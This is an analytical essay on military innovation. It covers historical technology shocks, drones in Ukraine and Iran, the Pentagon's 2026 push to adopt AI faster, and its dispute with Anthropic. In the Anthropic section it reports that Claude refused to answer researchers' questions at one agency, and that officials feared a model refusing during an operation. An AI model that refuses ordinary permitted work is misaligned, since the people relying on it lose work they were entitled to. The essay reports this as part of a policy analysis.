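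In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen asked why well-run makers of computer disk drives kept losing their markets to newcomers. He found that the established firms failed because they listened to their best customers. The newcomers' smaller drives at first stored too little for those customers, so the firms sensibly ignored the drives. Makers of smaller computers bought them instead, and the drives improved until they were good enough for the original customers too.

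By analogy, planning software would first catch on in a militia or a small army with hardly any staff, where a mediocre plan is better than none. A large army would compare the software with its own experienced planners and reject it for too long. This pattern fits cheap drones better than Maven, because American generals were among Maven's earliest and keenest users.

Armies also differ from firms in ways that limit the analogy. A disk-drive maker sees its sales figures every month, but an army may wait decades for a war to test its choices. Military Strategy Magazine argues that only combat can show whether an innovation succeeds. An enemy also works constantly to make a new weapon fail, which companies don't usually do to each other's products. And a country may lose a war if its army relies on the wrong weapon, whereas a customer whose cheap drive breaks can buy another one. Some of the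 caution that looks like complacency in Christensen's firms is therefore sensible in an army.

### US naval aviation, 1921 to 1942

The US Navy had plenty of early evidence about air power. In 1921 Army bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test. In a 1929 exercise the carrier Saratoga slipped away from the fleet and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 about 150 aircraft from two carriers staged a mock attack on Pearl Harbor at dawn on a Sunday. In November 1940, 21 British torpedo planes put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto.

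Battleship officers dominated the Navy, and they had reason to doubt aircraft, which in the 1920s had a short range and carried small bombs. *Back to the Futures* (Simmons, Raisch and colleagues, 2024), a student project at the US Army War College, credits the Navy with correctly identifying Japan as its likely opponent and spending its limited funds on carriers and amphibious doctrine.

The Navy's aviators also had a route to senior command, which Rosen considers essential. Rear Admiral William Moffett ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933, and a 1926 law reserved command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation. Ambitious officers therefore learned to fly. Ernest King, who led the Navy in the Second World War, qualified as a pilot at 48, and William Halsey did so at 52.

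Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships there. Six months later, American carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at Midway. The Navy could recover so quickly because it had begun the war with seven large carriers and had ordered more in 1940. Essex, the first of the new class, took about 20 months to build, so a navy that started building carriers after Pearl Harbor would have had none to send to Midway. The Navy was also lucky that the Pacific Fleet's carriers were away from Pearl Harbor when the Japanese struck, and it was helped by American codebreakers, who learned of the Midway operation in advance.

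The same navy did much worse with its submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, which ran too deep and had faulty detonators. The Bureau of Ordnance had designed it and had hardly ever tested it with a live warhead, because torpedoes were expensive. Annual exercises had given officers some evidence for their arguments about carriers, but they could not reveal the bad detonators because practice torpedoes carried dummy warheads. When captains reported duds, the bureau tended to blame the crews. The navy did not correct the faults until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years into the war.

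### The October 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Egyptian infantry carried Saggers, Soviet anti-tank missiles that an operator steers through a trailing wire. Batteries of anti-aircraft missiles protected both Arab armies. Neither weapon was secret, since Egyptian soldiers had already used Saggers in skirmishes along the Suez Canal, and Soviet-made missiles had shot down several Israeli jets there in 1970.

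Earlier success was the main obstacle to change. According to the Hoover Institution, the triumph of Israel's armoured divisions in 1967 convinced its army that tanks would win future wars too. The army neglected combined arms, which means using tanks, infantry and artillery to protect one another. In 1973 its tanks charged dug-in Egyptian infantry largely alone, and the division defending the Suez Canal lost more than half of its about 290 tanks within a day. On 7 October the air force attacked Syria's missile batteries using outdated information about their positions. It destroyed one battery and lost six jets.

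Over the whole war, Israel lost more than 2,500 soldiers, several hundred tanks and about 100 aircraft, roughly a quarter of its combat planes. The missiles caused only some of these losses. Later examinations of damaged tanks generally found that Saggers had caused a minority of the tank losses, and surprise did much of the harm.

Israel's ground forces adapted quickly. Tank crews learned to watch for launches, keep moving and fire at the Sagger operators, who had to guide each missile to its target, and commanders again used infantry and artillery to support the tanks. Ten days into the war, Israeli troops crossed the canal and began destroying the anti-aircraft missile batteries, which allowed Israeli aircraft to operate there again. The air force took much longer to develop its own way of defeating the batteries. In June 1982, it used decoy drones, jamming and anti-radar missiles to destroy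 most of Syria's batteries in Lebanon in an afternoon.

The US Army learned from this war without fighting in it. General William DePuy, who ran its new training and doctrine command, sent officers to study the battlefields. They were struck that the two sides had lost more tanks in under three weeks than the Army kept in Europe. DePuy's 1976 field manual stressed the lethality of modern weapons and the need for combined arms. Critics found it too defensive, and the Army replaced it in 1982. The Army also opened a large training centre in the Californian desert, where units fought realistic mock battles against a skilled opposing force. But after Vietnam many officers also preferred to focus on tank warfare in Europe, and the Army let much of what it knew about guerrillas lapse.

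### Roadside bombs in Iraq

That neglect hurt American forces in Iraq, where insurgents began burying old artillery shells beside roads in 2003 and setting them off with wires, phones or garage-door openers. Most American troops drove Humvees, light trucks that usually had no armour. Rhodesia and South Africa had already developed a solution in the 1970s, building vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below.

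American forces didn't buy such vehicles in large numbers until 2007. Officials had expected a short war, and the services wanted to keep money for the vehicles they planned to buy later. Marine commanders in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but their headquarters chose to put more armour on Humvees instead. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, who said he had learned about the vehicles from a newspaper, made them the Pentagon's top procurement priority in May 2007. Thousands had reached Iraq by 2008, and the programme eventually cost more than $40 billion.

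Roadside bombs caused roughly half of American combat deaths in Iraq. It is hard to say how many of these deaths the military would have prevented by buying heavy mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) earlier, because the insurgents built larger and armour-piercing bombs as the vehicles improved, and the violence was already falling when most of the MRAPs arrived. In *The MRAP Boondoggle* (2012), the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued that MRAPs reduced casualties no more than armoured trucks that cost about a third as much. If they are right, the worst delay was in armouring the first Humvees in 2003 and 2004.

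| | US naval aviation | October 1973 | Roadside bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known beforehand** | Mock carrier raids from 1929 | Both kinds of missile already in use | Blast-resistant vehicles since the 1970s |
| **What blocked change** | Battleship officers, weak early aircraft, little money | Faith in tanks after 1967 | Hopes of a short war, plans for other vehicles |
| **Cost of the shock** | About 2,400 dead at Pearl Harbor | Over 2,500 dead and 100 aircraft lost | Roughly half of US combat deaths |
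| **Recovery** | Six months | Ten days on the ground, nine years in the air | Four to five years |

None of the theories explains all three cases. Rosen's explains the carriers and Posen's explains what Gates did, but the Israeli crews of 1973 changed their methods within days without new promotion paths or civilian orders. Recovery time seems to have depended mainly on what had to change. The Israelis already had the infantry and artillery they needed. The Americans in Iraq needed factories to build new vehicles. The Navy needed admirals who understood aircraft, and developing them takes decades, but it had started in time. Recovering from a failure of machine advice would involve both quick and slow changes, because a company can correct a program overnight, but a headquarters that has let its manual skills lapse will need far longer to retrain people.

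### Information technology and bureaucracy

Weapons may be a poor guide to software, so earlier information systems deserve separate study. *Information in War* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2022) examines four cases: radar, the first computerised air-defence network, the digital projects of the 1990s and the Predator drone. It considers how freely information circulates in an organisation and whether its members have a mental framework for making sense of a new tool, two ideas borrowed from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. An innovation can therefore fail because officers don't see its use, or because the organisation's structure blocks it even when they do.

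Britain built a working radar network before the Second World War, unlike the United States and France. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) credit a close group of officers and scientists who shared a vision of air defence and worked in institutions flexible enough to let them pursue it. The US Army had less success in the 1990s. According to Jensen and his co-authors, its chief, General Gordon Sullivan, wanted to redesign units around digital information, but he faced entrenched interests while also having to supply troops for Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans, and the change took another generation.

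They propose judging whether AI is changing a force by whether the force builds new command arrangements and entirely new units. Adding programs to old staffs would resemble what some armies did between the world wars, when they handed out tanks to infantry platoons instead of forming armoured divisions. By this test, a targeting cell of 20 people would count as real change, but giving a Maven account to every member of an unchanged staff would not.

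The book's evidence is uneven. Heather Venable, in a review also titled *Information in War* (Air University Press), notes that the book spends 43 pages on radar and about 12 on the air-defence network. She finds little support for its claim that the US Air Force adopted the network because it was a young and therefore open organisation. She also points out that hardly anyone would argue against the book's main conclusion, that AI will do best where diverse groups can experiment and challenge accepted ideas.

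A new kind of unit may not be an improvement, though the test assumes it is. Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation can weaken a force, especially when its commitments exceed its resources. The force then cuts old capabilities to fund new ones before it has clear evidence that the new ones work. Britain's army did this between the world wars, when it designed armoured divisions with too few infantry and guns to support the tanks, and it suffered for this against Rommel in North Africa. Israel made a similar mistake before 1973. A headquarters that dismissed most of its targeting staff based on the results of an exercise would run the same kind of risk.

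### Biddle's case for continuity

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, doubts that new weapons transform war as often as people claim. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that how a force fights matters more than which weapons it has. By 1918, armies had learned to survive machine guns and heavy artillery by spreading out, using cover and concealment, and moving in small groups while others fired to keep the enemy from shooting back. In his view, these methods can enable troops to survive very lethal weapons, and troops who haven't mastered them will suffer terribly even against ordinary ones.

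Biddle's 2023 op-ed in Military Times, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, tests this on the war that seems to contradict it most. He compared tank losses in Ukraine, which many people took as proof that the tank was obsolete, with losses in earlier wars.

| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those held at the start |
|---|---|
| Britain, Battle of Amiens, 1918 (four days) | 98% |
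| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Russia and Ukraine, each, 2022–23 (18 months) | More than 50% |

Few people called the tank obsolete in 1918 or 1943. Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery, which was then causing most of the casualties in Ukraine. He estimated that Ukrainian guns, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. The figure has risen steadily by about 0.05 a year, and in percentage terms it has risen slightly more slowly since the 1940s than it did between the world wars. The Ukraine estimate relies on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of Russian casualties, which may well be too high, but a lower count would strengthen Biddle's argument.

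He attributes the gradual trend to adaptation. For example, the United States gave Ukraine satellite-guided rockets in June 2022, and the Russians learned to jam the guidance signals. Both sides also dispersed and hid.

Marchetti, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, studied conflicts in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that drones alone did not have revolutionary effects. The think tank CNAS (2024) found that drones gave neither side in Ukraine a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's commercial technology.

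Salinas and LeVay argued in 2025 that drones were at the forefront of a military revolution. But in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they compare drones with medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the Roman state that had trained good infantry was gone. Similarly, they argue that drones flourish in Ukraine because Russia's army can't coordinate tanks, infantry and aircraft well enough to move. In their view, a more capable army would drive off the drone operators and leave them few fixed targets.

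### Replies to Biddle

The war has changed since Biddle wrote in August 2023. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports that Ukraine made and used about 4 million drones in 2025, and that drone units have 20% of its personnel but cause over 80% of enemy casualties. If his figures and Biddle's are roughly right, drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties in under three years. A trend in casualties per artillery round can't show that change. Zagorodnyuk is a former Ukrainian defence minister and has reason to promote his country's methods, but a figure well below 80% would still be a large change.

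He defines a revolution in military affairs as a shift in which new technology leads to new methods and forces lasting changes in organisation. He thinks the new development is that precision weapons have become cheap enough to use in enormous numbers. Their low price helps to answer the common objection that most small drones miss. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites a finding that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets in 2024. At that rate, a unit needs to launch an average of 2.5 to 5 drones for each one that arrives. If a drone costs $500, an illustrative price, each arrival costs $1,250 to $2,500, far less than most guided missiles. A drone that reaches its target may still fail to destroy it, especially if the target is an armoured vehicle.

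Dispersal also limits what a force can do, which loss rates don't measure. Tanks that hide several kilometres from the front survive, but they no longer do what an army bought them for. The U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* describes this dilemma. A force needs mass to take and hold ground, but massing under cheap drones gets soldiers killed. Biddle could reply that machine guns posed the same dilemma in 1915 and that armies solved it.

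Salinas and LeVay's argument is hard to test, because one can call any army incompetent after drones have defeated it. They concede that no two large forces with modern drones have yet met on the move, before either could dig in, so nobody knows how a more capable army would fare. They also wonder whether Western analysts, themselves included, judged Russia too much by Western ideas of good fighting. In the October 2026 podcast *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues were still discussing the wider question of whether a revolution is under way.

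This dispute matters less to a force worried about shock, because Biddle's averages mostly describe armies that have had time to adapt, and a shock happens before they do. Tanks remained useful after the 1973 war, as he would have predicted, but that did not help the crews by the Suez Canal on the first day. If he is right that how a force uses its equipment matters more than the equipment itself, two headquarters with identical software for machine advice could get very different results, much as the American services did with Patriot and Aegis.

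### Shocks that nobody remembers

The three cases can't show how likely a shock is, because they are famous for having happened, and there is little to remember when an armed force adapts in time to prevent a disaster. The October 1973 war includes one such adaptation that few people outside navies know about. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles, killing 47 of its crew. Israel's navy then spent six years developing missile boats, jammers and decoys. In 1973 its enemies fired dozens of Styx missiles at those boats and hit none, while the boats sank several enemy ships.

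People also forget false alarms about new technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Drone Revolution That Isn't* lists machine guns, strategic bombers and cyber weapons among the inventions that enthusiasts expected to make older forces obsolete. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part III* (2023), Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo acknowledge that military information technology has had more failures than successes, and that several great powers were pursuing death rays while Britain was building its radar network. In the late 1950s, the US Army reorganised its divisions to fight on an atomic battlefield, then abandoned the design within a few years.

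An exaggerated alarm can also be useful. British planners of the 1930s feared that German bombing might kill 600,000 people in two months. It killed about 60,000 civilians in the whole war, but the fear of bombers also led Britain to pay for radar and fighters, without which the toll might have been much higher. The case could count as a false alarm, a successful adaptation or both.

This makes it risky to draw lessons from disasters alone. Somebody warned of each of the three shocks, but that doesn't show how often such warnings prove right. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new technologies cause a shock, and that experts warn about all 10 and also about 60 of the harmless ones. A historian who studies only the shocks will find a warning before every one, but an officer who hears a warning has only a 10 in 70 chance, or about 14%, of facing a shock. That could still justify a cheap precaution,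 such as a realistic exercise, but would hardly justify rebuilding the whole force.

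## Signs of shock and adaptation in the US military today

In 2026 the US military failed to detect a drone that killed six soldiers, told its offices to adopt new AI models much faster, and banned a supplier whose language model it was using in a war. Each could be an early sign of a technology shock or a result of the ordinary difficulties of adapting. Recent events are easier to judge than the famous disasters in one respect, because there are also figures for failed attacks.

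### The drone at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March, the day after Operation Epic Fury began, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. It killed six members of the 103rd Sustainment Command, an Army Reserve unit that manages supplies, and wounded more than 30 other troops. According to an Associated Press article in The Straits Times, *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the troops had been sheltering in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. No alarm sounded before the drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later.

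Army investigators concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. They found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected the drone. The readable parts of their heavily redacted report do not recommend disciplining anyone. Many survivors disagree with the investigators. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, the unit's deputy chief of operations, complained to Congress on 13 November that leaders had ignored warnings, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. He wants an outside investigation.

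| | Army report and senior leaders | Soldiers who were there |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of attack | Low, because the port was a commercial hub | High, because intelligence showed it on an Iranian target list |
| Air defence | All US bases in Kuwait had layered defences | The port had no system of its own, and the nearest Patriot was ill equipped to stop drones |
| Bunkers | Enough for everyone, with upgraded doors | No doors on the bunker one soldier used, and troops still filling sandbags when the war began |
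| Headquarters | Fortified, according to Hegseth | Trailers behind concrete walls meant to stop car bombs |

Some of these statements are compatible, since Kuwait as a whole could have had several layers of air defence while the port had none. The target list means little unless one knows how long it was, because a list of several hundred sites would not have singled out the port. But photographs or delivery records could show whether the bunkers had doors, and investigators heard some of the complaints in sworn statements. The claim of "every effort" is therefore hard to accept. Ramsbottom's account is somewhat more credible because he includes himself among those who failed. He says a senior sergeant promised a counter-drone system that never came, though IBTimes UK's *Trump's Claims of Effective Defences Contrasted With Whistleblower's Account* notes that this doesn't establish whether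 anyone had formally requested one.

Commanders had moved the headquarters from nearby Camp Arifjan to spread out forces that Iran might attack. Dispersal is a sensible defense against ballistic missiles because each missile can then destroy less. But it also leaves more sites to defend, which helps an enemy with thousands of cheap drones, so the move may have increased the danger from drone attacks.

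It is unclear how new the drone was. Anews, a Turkish outlet, relays a Washington Post report that it was a jet-powered version of Iran's Shahed, that it dived vertically, and that military briefers told families it used "new, advanced technology" that nobody could detect at the time. Iran may have modified this drone, but it had publicly displayed a jet-powered Shahed in 2023, so the type was already known. Israeli officers similarly knew about the Sagger missile before it destroyed their tanks in 1973.

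Anews also relays a report in The Atlantic that Pentagon leaders rejected repeated advice from US officers in Germany to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the Middle East. Ukraine had used them successfully against Shaheds. If the report is right, the decision looks much like the refusal to buy mine-resistant vehicles in 2005, because a proven remedy existed and people in the force were asking for it. Interceptors still might not have saved the six soldiers, because troops have to detect a drone before launching an interceptor at it, and a jet-powered Shahed is harder to catch than the slower kind. The case for interceptors rests more on the thousands of drones that American forces did detect.

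The all-clear may have been an error of omission. Some soldiers told the Associated Press that higher-ranking officers had pushed for it, but AP could not establish who made the decision (*Soldiers and Gold Star families press Army leadership*). If that person relied on empty radar screens, they took the lack of an alert as evidence of safety, even though an empty screen could not rule out a drone that the radar couldn't detect.

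### The attacks that failed

President Trump said on 16 November that Iran had launched 8,000 to 9,000 attack drones and about 2,000 ballistic missiles since the war began, and that only two drones and one missile had killed Americans. He claimed that 99.99% had failed to get through or caused no American deaths, but his own numbers give about 99.97%. IBTimes UK points out that this is not an interception rate. It includes drones that got through without killing any Americans, such as one that burns an empty hangar. Army investigators said only that American and allied forces intercepted most of the attacks.

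Trump's figures are encouraging in one respect. Both fatal drone attacks happened on 1 March, and by his account none of the drones launched in the following eight months killed an American. If every drone had been equally dangerous, and a tenth of them had flown by the end of that day, the chance that both fatal ones came from that tenth would be 1%. If 30% had flown by then, which is possible because the opening attacks were so intense, the chance would be 9%. So the drones probably became less dangerous. Better defences might explain this, but so might troops leaving exposed sites or Iran choosing other targets.

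Death counts also leave out damage to equipment. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Scharre (2026) counts at least eight American aircraft destroyed or damaged in the 39 days to 8 April. Iranian missiles destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft, which left the US fleet with 15 and no replacement for years. The missiles also hit five refuelling aircraft and several ground radars.

Scharre writes that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 missiles and drones, and that Iran launched more than 6,600 at countries in the region. That would be an interception rate of about a quarter, which is inconsistent with the Army's claim that "most" were intercepted and with his own description of the missile defences as effective. The 1,700 is probably an early or partial count. Calculating the actual rate would require launch and interception counts for the same dates and places.

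His main worry is the price of success. The Shahed costs about $35,000, or $7,000 on some recent estimates.

| Interceptor | Price | Multiple of a $35,000 drone | Multiple of a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

These ratios overstate the problem in one way. A $4 million missile is a bargain if it saves a $300 million aircraft, so the defender should compare the missile's price with the likely damage as well as with the drone's price. Stocks are the more serious constraint. By June the United States had used about half its Patriot missiles and between 50% and 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at greater heights. Scharre expects rebuilding these stocks to take years. A force can win nearly every engagement this way and have too few interceptors left for the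 first week of its next war, so an apparently successful defence could lead to a shock somewhere else.

### An order to go faster

Iran's drones exposed American forces to an enemy's technology, and the Pentagon's leaders fear such exposure enough to take risks with their own technology. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out an AI strategy for its senior leaders and commanders, which officials call the AI Acceleration Strategy. It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists testing, certification, contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing among the "blockers" the board can waive.

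The strategy also requires suppliers to be able to get their latest models into use within 30 days of public release. Holland & Knight describes this 30-day rule as a primary criterion for future purchases. A commander could presumably still decline to use a new model, but software buyers now have a strong reason to favour companies that deliver quickly.

In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth defended the approach by calling barriers to AI development "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". They have a reasonable case. People died in Iraq because purchasing was slow, and a rule that keeps a better tool from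 analysts for a year may also cause bad strikes that nobody will trace to it.

On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era directive on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The memorandum's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance (making sure that systems are reliable, controllable and lawful) and accountability.

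Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support much of the policy and agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. But they argue that the Pentagon has not built the testing staff, legal capacity and infrastructure that faster adoption needs. NSPM-11 named no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. Waiving a rule also removes only one kind of obstacle. Steckler's study of autonomous drones, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), counts eight bottlenecks.

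The Pentagon set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and, as of mid-August, had said nothing about the projects' status. Missed deadlines are common in defence, and this delay could even mean that someone found a fault and took it seriously. But the Pentagon has clearly expanded access to AI faster than it has demonstrated results. GenAI.mil, a platform that offers language models to the department's three million personnel, opened in December 2025, and by mid-2026 the Pentagon reported over a million users of AI models. Horowitz's theory of military adoption predicts roughly this pattern for a tool that is cheap to buy but hard for a military to absorb.

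### Whether a month is long enough

Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing a system once and then using it for years can't work for language models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The models had to answer from memory, whereas an analyst's model would usually have documents to work from, so the rates in a headquarters are probably much lower. Still, a model's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another, so somebody has to test each task separately.

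Thirty days can be enough for such a test. A headquarters would need about 1,140 cases with known answers for each model to have a good chance of detecting whether replacing a model raises the error rate on one task from 2% to 4%. If checking an answer takes five minutes, one person can check the new model's answers in 95 hours, or 12 working days. Testing eight suppliers' models on ten tasks would take 7,600 hours, or about a month's work for 43 people. Measuring how many of the models' errors analysts catch would take longer.

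These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the deadline is less of a problem than the shortage of testers and of cases with known answers. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has gone from one supplier to eight without hiring more testers. The numbers also show why this weakens the checks even if every rule stays in force.

Whether to wait for the test depends on how soon staff would notice a bad model without it. Suppose the old model makes 50 errors a month, and the new one has a 90% chance of making 30 and a 10% chance of making 150. Testing for a month delays the likely improvement, which adds an expected 0.9 × 20 = 18 errors. Skipping the test adds an expected 0.1 × 100 = 10 errors for each month a bad model would go unnoticed. The test is worth the delay if that would take more than 18 / 10 = 1.8 months.

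The Pentagon's leaders may be right to skip a long test of models for office work, because a clerk will see within days that a supply form is wrong. Targeting staffs seldom get such feedback, so they could keep using a bad model for the rest of a campaign. The calculation behind skipping the test also treats all errors as equally serious. This favours haste because it overlooks that a new model's faults would reach every headquarters in the same month.

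Kane and Chaudhry add that a rushed Pentagon rollout can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has mapped, and then work around it. This response is known as algorithm aversion.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also removed Anthropic's model, Claude, from its own staffs. It wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, so it rejected Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it argued that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Anthropic replied that surveillance by AI threatens privacy. It also said that today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports. After talks failed in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated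 the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The courts have disagreed about the two designations.

| | Under defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

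In the California case, Judge Rita Lin called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works, which Anthropic could have explained if asked.

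The appeals court considered a narrower question, whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the evidence the court accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could, in theory, send updates.

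On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is the latest known step, and for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work.

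In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly without a count of the rehearing requests the court refused.

For a headquarters, the legal merits matter less than the worry both sides share, that a model might fail to do what its users need at a critical moment. The Pentagon's fear of a refusal in mid-operation is reasonable, but it applies to any model trained to decline some requests, so banning one supplier doesn't remove the risk from the others. By imposing the ban, the Pentagon also gave up a working tool in the middle of a war.

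It is hard to tell how well the military absorbed the loss. One estimate was that recertifying a replacement would take 12 to 18 months, but the Pentagon's exit took just over seven months from the February order, and less in Maven by Michael's account. The estimate may have been too long, or the replacements may have gone through shorter checks, which the Barrier Removal Board can allow. If the checks were shortened, the military avoided a sudden loss by accepting more risk from hurried adoption, and the smooth handover that officials describe would be less reassuring.

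### Eight suppliers instead of one

On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of companies approved to supply leading AI models for its most secret networks from one to eight. This reduces the risk of losing every model at once. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of leaving or being expelled by the government in a given year. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance of losing the only model. With eight independent suppliers, the chance of losing them all is negligible, but the chance of losing at least one is 34%. Losing a supplier becomes routine, so staffs need to be good at switching models.

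The suppliers aren't fully independent of one another either. Scharre reports that over 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter urging their companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, and one controversial operation could provoke protests at several firms at once. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with government policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A change of policy could therefore make several suppliers unacceptable at the same time. Having eight models also doesn't help a staff that has lost its data link or can reach the models only through Maven.

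### Forecasts of American readiness

Few people in this debate think the US military can safely stay as it is. Scharre thinks its technological lead is shrinking and won't return, because drones and AI come from commercial markets open to everyone. He expects that within a few months China's armed forces will have models as capable as those the US used for planning in Iran. The side that uses the tools best would then win, and he doubts that the US services will adapt quickly enough. The Navy, for example, turned its planned carrier-based combat drone into a refuelling aircraft, which he thinks it did to save pilots' jobs.

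Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. Ukraine makes four million drones a year and the US Army is acquiring 50,000, but most of Ukraine's are short-range weapons for a land front and would be of little use over the Pacific. He writes that the United States "simply isn't good at" responding quickly, then describes how it fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about 18 months once Gates made them a priority. Both claims can be true only if the country adapts slowly before a shock and quickly after one, which is plausible but less gloomy than his conclusion. He also cites Biddle's finding that opponents in past land wars were usually within three years of each other in technology. If so, near-parity is normal, and a country that loses its technological lead could still win a war.

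Milley and Schmidt (2024) gave an earlier warning, in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, that American forces could not defend against an onslaught of drones, that ten-year buying cycles locked the Pentagon into old technology, and that the military had not yet embraced AI. Mark Milley had just retired as the country's top military officer, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The attacks of March 2026 partly confirmed the warning about drones, since Iran inflicted real damage but did not stop the American campaign. The claim about AI quickly went out of date.

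Schmidt discloses in the article that he has long invested in defence technology companies, which gain if the Pentagon takes his advice. He also chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, whose *Offset X Evolved* (2025) repeated that allied militaries are not ready, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent warnings. Dissenters include Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, whose essay "The Mirage of China's Military Edge" appeared in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Scharre's. Horowitz, another dissenter, said in CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* that war is increasingly different but that this "doesn't mean that everything has changed".

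Serving officers tend to be more cautious than Hegseth about where to use AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" about its role in lethal force, and that operators must be confident the force will land only where they intend. National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* also reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley told lawmakers that, in the Iran war, AI tools had quickly downgraded highly classified intelligence so that drone operators could see it. An error in downgrading could leak a secret, but it wouldn't by itself select a target.

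Bradley and Hegseth could both be right, because the military can buy software quickly and still restrict its use in strikes. Helen Toner of Georgetown University expects commanders to be careful out of self-interest, since they want to avoid friendly fire and civilian deaths as well as hit the enemy. She is probably right about most of them. But the senior officers who reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike had the same interest, and the pressure to meet a deadline overrode it.

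### Telling a shock from ordinary adaptation

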